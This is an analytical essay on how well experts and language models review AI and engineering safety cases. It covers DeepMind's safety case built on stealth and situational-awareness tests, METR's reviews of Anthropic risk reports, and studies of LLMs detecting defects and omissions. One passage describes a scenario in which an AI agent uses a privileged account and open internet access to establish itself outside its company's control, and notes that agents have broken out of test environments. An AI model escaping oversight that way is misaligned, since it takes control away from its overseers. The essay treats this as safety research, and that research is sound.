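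In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail the tests because it gives up too easily or is bad at using tools, rather than because it lacks awareness. The reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't reliably do the particular things tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks basic situational awareness in deployment.

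Even experts struggle to make this sort of judgement consistently. The reviewers say in one appendix that two of the five stealth tests provide little evidence about stealth, but in another they count the same two tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

The reviewers found one problem with the evidence only because they opened the citations. DeepMind claimed expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, and cited two sources. One of them also describes ways for AI systems to go wrong without situational awareness.

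The reviewers found that the safety case didn't consider human error. In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher sets up a test environment with a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent uses them to establish itself outside the company's control. The reviewers don't think the agent would need situational awareness or stealth, though both would help. AI agents have since broken out of real test environments, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

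This omission is a gap only if the top claim covers accidents. Most of DeepMind's paper is about harm through scheming, which would exclude accidents, but the top claim isn't limited to scheming, and the reviewers thought the broad wording was deliberate. DeepMind could close the gap without new evidence by narrowing the claim, but the danger would remain, and another safety case would have to address it.

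### Missing from the case, or only from the paper

The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or had written it as research. They found no full record of hazards, no targets for reducing risk and no detailed account of who would oversee the model. DeepMind may have all of these but not have published them, and an outside reader cannot check. The reviewers therefore recommend that developers say when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

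The uncertainty about purpose also affects how much weight the criticisms deserve, because the reviewers judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision. They say that where a system could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing behaviour alone. By that standard, any safety case that rests on behavioural tests would fail, however good it was. Nobody gave the same team a sound case to review, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Their detection rate is also unknown, because nobody has a complete list of the real gaps.

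Several of their recommendations are meant to keep reviewers from simply following the developer's thinking. They advise reviewers to work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and which parts of the case are weakest, before reading the developer's view of either. Team members should do this separately before comparing notes. Reviewers should also start by asking what decision the case supports and exactly which system it covers. Had the team been in closer contact with DeepMind, it might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of spending time reconstructing it.

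This kind of review takes too long. DeepMind meant the case to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months, and a three-month review takes up most of that period. This review was published nearly a year after the case.

### When the developer shares more

Some outside reviewers get much better access. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

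METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows most clearly the difference that access makes. Anthropic had argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

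The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic's correspondence with METR showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Even a careful expert could not have discovered this from the public report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

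Other gaps were visible in the public text. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but the report gave no argument for it. The report also left out partial automation. Progress could still speed up dramatically if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So the conclusion was probably true, even though Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. A reviewer who is asked only whether the conclusion is right could approve such a report and miss every gap in it.

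In exchange for access to the unpublished material, METR gave Anthropic the right to veto publication of its review. METR received the material on 6 March 2026 and finished the review on 27 April. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR hopes future agreements will allow only redactions. While companies hold such vetoes, outsiders can infer little from the lack of a published critical review.

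Companies can also decide whether an outside review happens. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report but had not, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety framework. It notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. In the United States, six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. That pledge is also voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

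### The DeepMind case as a test for AI reviewers

The team that reviewed DeepMind's case did not test an AI reviewer on it, so their work doesn't show how many of the 20 defeaters a model would have found. Their list could serve as a partial answer key for such a test, but DeepMind printed 10 of the defeaters in its own paper, so a model could reach a 50% detection rate by copying them. The 10 that the reviewers added would be a fairer test, provided the model had not seen the review during training.

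## How well do language models review engineering assurance cases?

Yu and colleagues had language models review assurance cases that people had written for ordinary engineered systems. They took five cases from published papers: one for an infusion pump, one for an instant-messaging server and three for car systems. The models reviewed four, and the fifth served as a worked example. All five are small, with 24 to 76 elements each.

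Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed each case against four criteria, which match the stages of review that SCSC recommends:

- **Comprehension:** can a reader trace each claim to its evidence?
- **Well-formedness:** does the structure have errors, such as circular arguments or claims with nothing under them?
- **Expressive sufficiency:** is the wording complete and clear?
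- **Criticism and defeat:** do the premises, taken together, establish the conclusion?

Yu and colleagues also compared three prompts. The plain prompt explained the notation and the criterion. A longer one added instructions to name the element, describe the problem and suggest a fix. The longest added the worked example and a person's review of it. Because a model's answers vary, they ran everything five times, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 reviews.

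### The infusion pump

The pump in this study lets patients give themselves pain relief. Its safety case claims that overinfusion, or delivering too much of the drug, "is mitigated", but gives no argument or evidence for this. Overinfusion is one of the faults that led the FDA to ask for safety cases. DeepSeek-R1, using the longest prompt, reported that the claim was unsupported and suggested adding pump tests, hazard analyses or clinical data.

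Gemini 2.0 Flash also found the unsupported claim, but it wrongly flagged the claim that *under*infusion is mitigated, which does have evidence beneath it. The diagram labels both claims G3, and Yu and colleagues think this caused the error. An engineer reading Gemini's review would see a correct objection and a false one in the same sentence, and would have to check the safety case to tell them apart.

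All four models also overlooked some unsupported elements in both the pump case and the messaging case. Some of these should have been easy to find, because GSN marks undeveloped claims with a hollow diamond and the prompts explained the symbol. Recognising that symbol is much simpler than analysing an argument.

### Middling scores and little agreement

Each model also scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The averages were between 2.5 and 3.75 for every combination of model, criterion and prompt. DeepSeek-R1 usually gave the harshest scores.

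Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual cases, so Yu and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often several raters agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each model gives a 3 half the time and a 4 the other half. Two models scoring at random would then agree 50% of the time. If they agree 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when the models agree less often than chance. Yu and colleagues calculated 12 kappas, one for each combination of criterion and prompt. They ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative.

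Yu and colleagues conclude that the models apply quite different standards to assurance cases. That may be right, but kappa would also be low if the four cases were about equally good, because even excellent reviewers' scores would then differ mainly by chance. Either way, a regulator could not use these scores to decide which case needs a closer look.

The written reviews matter more than the scores. One of the co-authors rated all 960 on three scales, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Informativeness is whether the review explains what is wrong, where and why. Coherence is how free it is from invented or false statements. Usefulness is how much it would help the person who wrote the case. Here are the averages over the four criteria, going from the plain prompt to the longest one:

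| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 → 1.2 | 2.4 → 1.9 | 3.4 → 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 → 1.3 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 3.9 → 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 → 1.5 | 2.8 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 2.8 | 4.4 → 3.1 |

The longest prompt made the reviews much more detailed but only slightly more accurate. A model told to name an element, describe a problem and suggest a fix will do all three whether or not the problem is real. GPT-4.1's reviews improved by almost two points on informativeness but not at all on coherence. Some reviews referred to elements that didn't exist.

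Other comments were true but too general to be useful. In the case for Baidu's self-driving software, two claims rest on the same operational testing logs. DeepSeek-R1 objected that the logs might not support both claims "if the evidence is not comprehensive", which could be said of any evidence that two claims share. Checking whether this is a real problem requires reading the logs, and the models had only the text of the case. For the same reason, they often criticised references to outside documents as vague when engineers who had those documents would have seen no problem.

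The reviews were most useful on well-formedness, where a model can find the problems by reading the text. Lower scores mean more useful reviews. With the step-by-step prompt and no example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.55 for usefulness on well-formedness and 2.7 on criticism and defeat. GPT-4.1 scored 1.85 and 3.2.

### Why the study has no detection rate

Yu and colleagues couldn't calculate what share of the gaps in the four cases a model had found, because they had no answer key listing them all. They say that proprietary and security concerns keep such material from being published. The study also has no false-alarm rate, because it didn't include any cases or claims that experts had agreed were sound.

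Someone who rates a review as informative and useful is judging what it contains and may not notice what it left out, so the ratings can't replace a direct check for omissions. Two co-authors separately rated a random sample and then agreed on guidelines, but only one rated the full set, so the published averages are one person's judgement.

Yu and colleagues report that the models consistently found at least half of the repeated labels, and that GPT-4.1 once listed all five in the pump case. They could have reported a similar count for unsupported claims, which would have been the most relevant number in the paper. A diagram of 27 elements is small enough for a person to count the unsupported ones.

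All four models have since been superseded, so these results are poor evidence of what current models miss.

### Planting the defects

A newer test does have an answer key. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, started with 112 short texts whose arguments people had already mapped as graphs, with statements as points and support or attack as links. They then damaged copies of the graphs, planting one defect in each:

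| Planted defect | Damaged graphs | Found in at least one of three runs | Found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two elements have the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to something that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| A chain of support runs in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found circular chains of links almost as well as it found repeated identifiers, which require comparing only two elements rather than following a whole chain.

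But the model also objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. Its verdict changed between runs on identical input for 6.2% of the undamaged graphs. Many of the false alarms involved exceptions, which are premises that block an argument. The model sometimes treated these as support and reported that the argument defeated itself. It objected to 13.8% of the undamaged graphs that contained exceptions and 5.6% of those that didn't.

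With a detection rate of about 98% and a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, the model is about 10 times as likely to flag a defective graph as a sound one, so a flag is strong evidence of a defect. But if 100 of 1,000 graphs were defective, the model would flag 98 of those and 88 of the 900 sound ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

Bąba and Chudziak also ran an ordinary program that checks the same rules exactly. It found every defect, raised no false alarms and never changed its verdict. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took almost three seconds. The perfect score was to be expected, because the planted defects were violations of the rules that the program enforces. Still, the comparison shows that a language model is the wrong tool for checking rules that someone can write down exactly.

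The graphs had only three to ten nodes. Other researchers have found that language models get worse at reasoning about graphs as the graphs grow, and Bąba and Chudziak think they saw no such decline because their graphs were small. The smallest case that Yu and colleagues collected has 24 elements, and full safety cases are far larger.

### The cheapest check that can decide

Bąba and Chudziak propose checking each property with whichever method takes the least effort and can still settle it. Exact programs run on every graph and reject any with a broken structure. Solvers then test what follows from the graph's logic. For example, if the medical chatbot's safety case recorded an unanswered objection that nobody had tested the filter, a solver could work out that the filter claim fails and which other claims fail with it. Language models review only what is left, such as whether the graph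 matches its source text. When the system is uncertain, AI models debate the question, and people decide whatever the debate doesn't settle.

Bąba and Chudziak's approach is sensible, but most of it is still a proposal. They haven't built the solver stage or tested the stages together, and they used only one model and one collection of texts.

Another of their results shows how a problem can go undetected at every stage. They had the same model add details to each graph. For three kinds of detail, they gave it a fixed list of permitted values, and it always chose from the list. For the type of reasoning behind each argument, they only asked informally for terms from a standard list, and in 24 of the 112 graphs the model entered something that wasn't a type of reasoning. The exact program had no list to compare the entries with, and the AI reviewer had no criterion to apply, so neither could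 catch the mistake.

Some tools for safety engineers already combine a model with exact checks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to look for hazards and then runs eight programs on the result. One program requires every item to have evidence and a confidence level, and another flags vague words such as "adequate" in safety constraints. If any errors remain, the engineer must write down a reason for overriding them before exporting the analysis.

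### Bare claims in diagrams and in prose

None of the four planted defects was an unsupported claim. All 112 undamaged graphs contain unsupported claims, which is normal in a short persuasive text because a chain of argument has to end somewhere. In a safety case, the chain is supposed to end in evidence, and if the case is already in diagram form, a program can check for this as easily as it can enforce a citation rule.

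In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write 70 assurance cases to show that a wildfire monitoring system meets the EU's cybersecurity rules for connected products. They counted 356 items of evidence in these cases, 49 of which did not point to any document. Counting finds such gaps instantly, but it does not assess the other 307 items. Those pointed to 42 different sources, only 22 of which had a file extension, so it is not certain that each citation has a proper document behind it.

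Ikhwantri and colleagues also trained a small model to judge whether one passage supports another. It was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor. This ability is more relevant than spotting an empty citation, but the test had at most 30 pairs of passages, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably. The researchers created unsupported pairs for training by matching evidence with unrelated claims. A model can learn to reject those pairs by checking whether both passages are about the same subject, which would not help it detect evidence that is on the right subject but too weak. The method also doesn't check whether the evidence is correct.

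A language model would be most useful for finding bare claims that a program can't detect. Many safety arguments are in prose, where someone must first work out which sentences are claims and which are support. Others have a label where the evidence should be, as the DeepMind case did for its claim about human employees. Neither experiment tested these harder kinds of bare claim, because Yu and colleagues converted their cases into structured text with every element labelled before giving them to the models, and Bąba and Chudziak's reviewer received finished graphs. Other researchers have come closer by deleting material from ordinary documents and testing whether models detect the omissions.

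### NASA's objections

Graydon and Lehman, two safety researchers at NASA, doubted the use of language models for assurance arguments before either experiment appeared. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they found 14 works on using language models to write assurance arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Eight of the works tested how well this worked, and they found none of the tests convincing.

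Four of the works tested models on notation, with questions such as how many kinds of element a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals available online, and knowing the notation does not show that a model can judge whether an aircraft is safe. Six checked whether models could reproduce something people had written. In one, a model was judged to have fully identified more than half of the known defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the published examples were older than the models, which may have been trained on them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that this performance would carry over to full safety arguments in any field.

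They also argued that the model should be tested together with the people who use it, because their combined performance is what matters. Engineers who used to search for problems would now supervise a model that does the searching, and nobody knows how well people do that job. The hard part of writing or reviewing a safety argument is thinking about the system, so automation may save little more than typing while making it more tempting to skip the thinking.

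The weakest part of the critique rests on a general view of language models as machines that repeat patterns without regard for truth. This view led Graydon and Lehman to expect that models would have trouble with unusual cases, but only measurement can show whether they do. A model that finds 97% of planted circular arguments is useful, however one describes the way it works.

Planting defects also addresses the complaint about reproducing human work. The researcher knows what is wrong with the text, so nobody has to treat one expert's list as complete, and a model gains less from remembering the original from its training. The complaint applies more to the study by Yu and colleagues, which used published cases that the models may have seen. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and included some recent cases to reduce the risk.

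*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gave a different defence in the same month. Viger's team uses language models to suggest defeaters, which engineers treat as questions. If the model invents a problem, the engineer wastes time or becomes too cautious, but the system is no less safe. In a study with eight practitioners, people and the model each found defeaters that the other missed.

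This works as long as engineers search as hard as they would have without the model. If they search less because they have already run the model, they will be falsely confident about whatever it missed. Viger says the tool should support human work, not replace it, but a company that adopts such a tool to save money has an obvious reason to cut the human work.

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, who works on assurance at City St George's, describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims from a project report. The models found the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but not the defeater itself. Bloomfield found the exercise helpful for understanding the system but also "somewhat addictive", and the long lists could bury the important issues and replace real thought. British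 nuclear regulators treat a safety case partly as a way for operators to show that they understand their plant, but a company could use AI to fix every flaw in the document without understanding the plant any better.

Graydon and Lehman's most practical question is what to compare an AI reviewer with. If models have absorbed common patterns of defeaters from their training data, someone could put those patterns in a checklist for engineers. Yu and colleagues didn't have people review the same four cases, with or without a checklist, and Bąba and Chudziak compared their model only with a program. An engineer with a good checklist might have found the unsupported overinfusion claim just as easily.

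## Why do AI reviewers overlook what is absent?

If someone deletes a line from a document, a reader who has both versions can find it by comparing them, and a short computer program can do so almost instantly. In mid-2025, many language models could not do it reliably. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the software. (F1 counts both overlooked lines and wrongly named ones.)

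Three of the models also did the reverse task, in which they had to find lines that the researchers had inserted:

| Model | Deleted lines, poems | Deleted lines, software | Inserted lines, poems | Inserted lines, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 35.7% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 31.3% | 99.5% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 29.0% | 99.5% | 86.2% |

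The average difference is 57 percentage points, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompt told the models this. Such lines stand out in a software change, whereas the deleted lines were as ordinary as the lines around them.

Fu and colleagues think the difficulty comes from how these models process text. For each word, a mechanism called attention compares it with the other words in the text and draws information from the relevant ones. This mechanism can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no words for it to compare, and the lines on either side look normal.

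To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude's average score rose from 67% to 83%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52% and Llama's from 40% to 62%. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. Llama still reached only 62% with every gap marked, so attention is probably not the whole problem.

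The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use them to find a single gap in an otherwise sound argument.

Newer models have since replaced all 14, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice missing evidence or a missing reasoning step, since a real reviewer rarely has the complete version to compare against.

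### Clinical notes with one known error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran a test closer to real review. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A second model can compare the note with the transcript and flag problems. In three published audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

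The researchers needed notes that were missing exactly one known fact. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the standard, because AI auditors found that all 98 notes they checked differed materially from the transcript. Instead, a model listed the important facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. On consultations where people had already written such a list, the method recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers then had models repair each note until it matched its list, and planted one error in a copy of the repaired note.

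Removing a fact completely was surprisingly hard. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts failed the checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally.

The final set has 500 pairs, each made up of a flawed note and its intact twin. The main tests used 495 of them. In 202 pairs, the flawed note has an added or altered fact. In the other 293 it has an omission, and Fox and colleagues graded these by how much of the fact is left:

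- **Complete removal (150 pairs):** nothing remains.
- **Fragment (86 pairs):** part of the original statement or its immediate surroundings remains.
- **Restatement (57 pairs):** the main statement is gone, but the note repeats the fact somewhere else.

### Eight ways to ask for a review

The reviewer was a model from OpenAI's GPT family, with reasoning switched off and a limit on answer length. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, covering every combination of three choices. They asked the model to check only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. They asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. They asked either once or eight times, combining the eight answers.

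Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but from 0.50 (chance) to 0.63 on omissions. Even the best design scored only 0.68 on omissions that the researchers had graded as critical.

The table shows three of the eight designs, followed by two methods that did better, which I'll call the pipeline and the listing prompt.

| Reviewer | Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
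|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The reviewer flagged 42% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the intact notes, so it was only about 1.3 times as likely to flag a note with an omission as an intact one.

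This comparison is fairer than the one in AbsenceBench because the added and altered facts were clinical details, not lines about Harry Potter. But the researchers took all 202 pairs with added or altered facts from an earlier version of the test and built most of the omissions later, so the two groups may differ in other ways. When they counted only the newer omissions, the gap grew slightly.

### Why the usual fixes failed

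In the eight designs, telling the reviewer to look for omissions raised both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. It flagged more bad notes but also more good ones, and did not become much better at telling them apart.

Composo's own commercial reviewer, whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", gave a slightly more encouraging result. Removing that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. This was the only wording change that improved detection without a measured downside, though paired discrimination was still only 0.56.

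Asking the model eight times raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.036. Repetition reduces random variation between answers, but it can't help much if the model never identifies the missing fact.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt and rewrites it based on the mistakes. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it. But it scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on 47 consultations that the program had not used, so the apparent gain was probably luck.

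An earlier GEPA run had produced a more interesting prompt, which told the reviewer to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It did badly, with a 23% detection rate and a 22% false-alarm rate. But the reviewer had to work through a long list with its reasoning switched off and little room to write. The listing prompt in the table is the same prompt, used after the researchers gave the reviewer more room.

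### Listing the facts, then checking each one

An AI reviewer asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing in particular to look up, but if it is asked "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", it can search the note for the answer. Both of the better methods replace the open question with a series of specific ones.

The pipeline does this in separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
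2. Another model removes weak or duplicate items and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the rest.
3. The reviewer decides whether each fact is present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones, so it was about nine times as likely to flag a note with an omission as an intact one. However, the false-alarm rate is based on only 3 of 112 intact notes. Each flag specifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it quickly.

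The listing prompt does everything in one request and returns a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. It caught more omissions (36.9%) but raised more false alarms (6.2%), and a reader can't tell from its flags what is missing. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

The last step of the pipeline substantially affects how many omissions it catches. If 1 of 38 facts is missing, the share of facts present drops by less than 3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between notes. Fox and colleagues compared both ways of using the same verdicts on the 47 unseen consultations. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

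They also tested whether the list alone was enough by giving the ordinary reviewer the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score. Paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 when the reviewer gave a separate verdict on each fact. So the list accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and requiring a verdict on each fact accounted for the rest.

The pipeline may have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers built the test in much the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. They reasonably counter that a cruder method, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, scored 0.80 on the same pairs. A physician also reviewed a sample of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. This check is weaker because the physician was one of the authors, although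 they did not know which judgment came from which reviewer.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact somewhere else. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 restatement pairs. The listing prompt flagged 4 (7%), about as often as it flagged intact notes.

For example, an abnormal finding may have been removed from the examination section of a note but still be mentioned in the doctor's assessment further down. A reviewer that checks whether the finding is anywhere in the note will correctly find that it is. In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the mention the researchers had removed.

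In 37 of the 61 pairs, the information missing from the examination section was still in the assessment or plan, where a careful reader would probably find it. One could argue that the reviewer was right not to flag the omission in those cases, but a doctor who looks only at the examination section would get the wrong impression. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tried it.

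The same thing can happen in a safety case. An appendix might mention that the medical chatbot's filter often fails on questions in Welsh, while the section meant to show that the filter works omits this finding.

### Reasoning, other models and real notes

The main tests had reasoning switched off, to match the cost and speed limits that companies often work under. Fox and colleagues later switched it on for several prompts, using the 47 unseen consultations:

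| Reviewer | Omissions, reasoning off | Omissions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, scored, asked once | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The same, with the pipeline's list of facts | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| A carefully handwritten prompt about omissions | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Listing prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Reasoning made up almost half the difference between the ordinary prompt's score and the 0.79 scored by a simpler version of the pipeline, which ran its checks with reasoning off. It also improved performance on added and altered facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close. Performance on restatements stayed close to chance.

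The table also gives reason to doubt the listing prompt, which did no better on this measure than an ordinary prompt when reasoning was on. Its practical advantage was that it gave almost every intact note a perfect 10, which made "below 10" a usable rule. The researchers didn't test whether a similar rule would have worked with the ordinary prompt.

With an ordinary prompt that asked about completeness, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 19% to 20% of omissions across three runs, with false-alarm rates between 1% and 4%. None of the eight designs came close to that with the GPT model. Gemini still scored far higher on added or altered facts (0.96) than on omissions (0.68). On the unseen consultations, using Gemini to check the pipeline's facts caught 22.1% of omissions, against 16.5% for the ordinary prompt at the same false-alarm rate, a much smaller improvement than with the GPT model. Some of Gemini's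 advantage may come from reasoning, which can't be turned fully off.

The planted errors were also more clear-cut than real ones. The researchers tried their methods on 261 notes written by commercial AI scribes. A panel of AI models had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the others, while the listing prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the flags on the other notes may have been correct, because real notes leave out many things and the panel could have missed some. After the researchers reset the listing prompt's cut-off for real notes, it caught 32% of the omissions with a 5% false alarm rate. The best of the eight designs caught 30% with a 10% false alarm rate.

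Composo has a commercial interest in these results, and the paper recommends its authors' own pipeline. The test, the prompts and most of the verdicts are public, so others can check the work. The paper acknowledges that no independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are failures of documentation. The gap in detection between added facts and missing ones seems solid to me, since it appeared in two families of models and under many prompts. The exact detection rates are much less likely to carry over to another setting.

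### A reviewer can question only what it can name

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) offers a more general explanation that doesn't depend on how attention works. Suppose the chatbot's safety case lists eight hazards, and a reviewer can ask an infallible adviser whether anything the reviewer names is a real hazard. Eight questions are enough to find any item that doesn't belong on the list.

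Suppose two chatbots have the same list of eight hazards. The list is complete for one, but the other also gives worse advice in long conversations. Unless the reviewer thinks to ask about long conversations, the adviser will give identical answers about both chatbots, so the reviewer can't tell which chatbot's list is complete. To certify that nothing is missing, the reviewer has to think of everything that could be missing, which is the same job as writing the list.

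There are exceptions. A reviewer who knew that there should be nine hazards would know that a list of eight was missing one, though not which one. If there are only a few candidates, the reviewer can ask about all of them. A reviewer can also notice a particular omission, but failing to notice one can't establish that the list is complete.

Chen and colleagues measured the practical effect with lists of synonyms. They inserted two wrong words into some lists, deleted two correct words from others, and asked models to repair them:

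| Reviewer | Inserted words caught | Deleted words restored | Unlisted words added per intact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models were six to seven times as likely to catch an inserted word as to restore a deleted one. The largest model restored more deleted words, partly because it suggested many more words. Some of those suggestions may have been good even if they weren't in the answer key, because the dictionary used as the key is incomplete.

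A second experiment avoided that problem. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, received 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfied the rule. Some lists had words inserted or deleted, and others were intact. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the inserted words and restored 64% of the deleted ones, but it also tried to remove words from 64% of the intact lists and add words to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, it scored 30 percentage points for inserted words and 9 for deleted words, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

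The model had all 15 words in front of it and could have found every omission by applying the rule to each one, so the argument about naming can't explain this result. A reviewer can therefore miss an omission either because it can't think of the missing item or because it has the item in view and doesn't check it. Listing the items and checking each one directly addresses the second failure, but it helps with the first only if the list comes from a reliable source.

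Reasoning works in a similar way. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write such a list itself, its F1 score rose from 0.67 with reasoning off to 0.98 with reasoning on, presumably because it could apply the rule word by word. When models wrote software tests, where no simple rule produces the right answer, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but didn't help GPT-5.1. Finding the hazards of a new AI system is more like writing software tests, since nobody has a rule that generates every hazard.

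Repeated review can also make a document cleaner without making it more complete, if each round mostly removes mistakes and rarely adds what is missing. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a school-assessment system they ran, in which AI models wrote and then reviewed the answer keys. Among the errors in those keys, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the grader that sorted the errors reached the same verdict just 25% of the time when given the same failed item again.

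### People miss omissions too

The argument about naming applies equally to people. The six experts who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case could not certify that they had found every gap either. But reviewers differ in how many possible gaps they can think of, and the experts' knowledge of past accidents helped them think of more.

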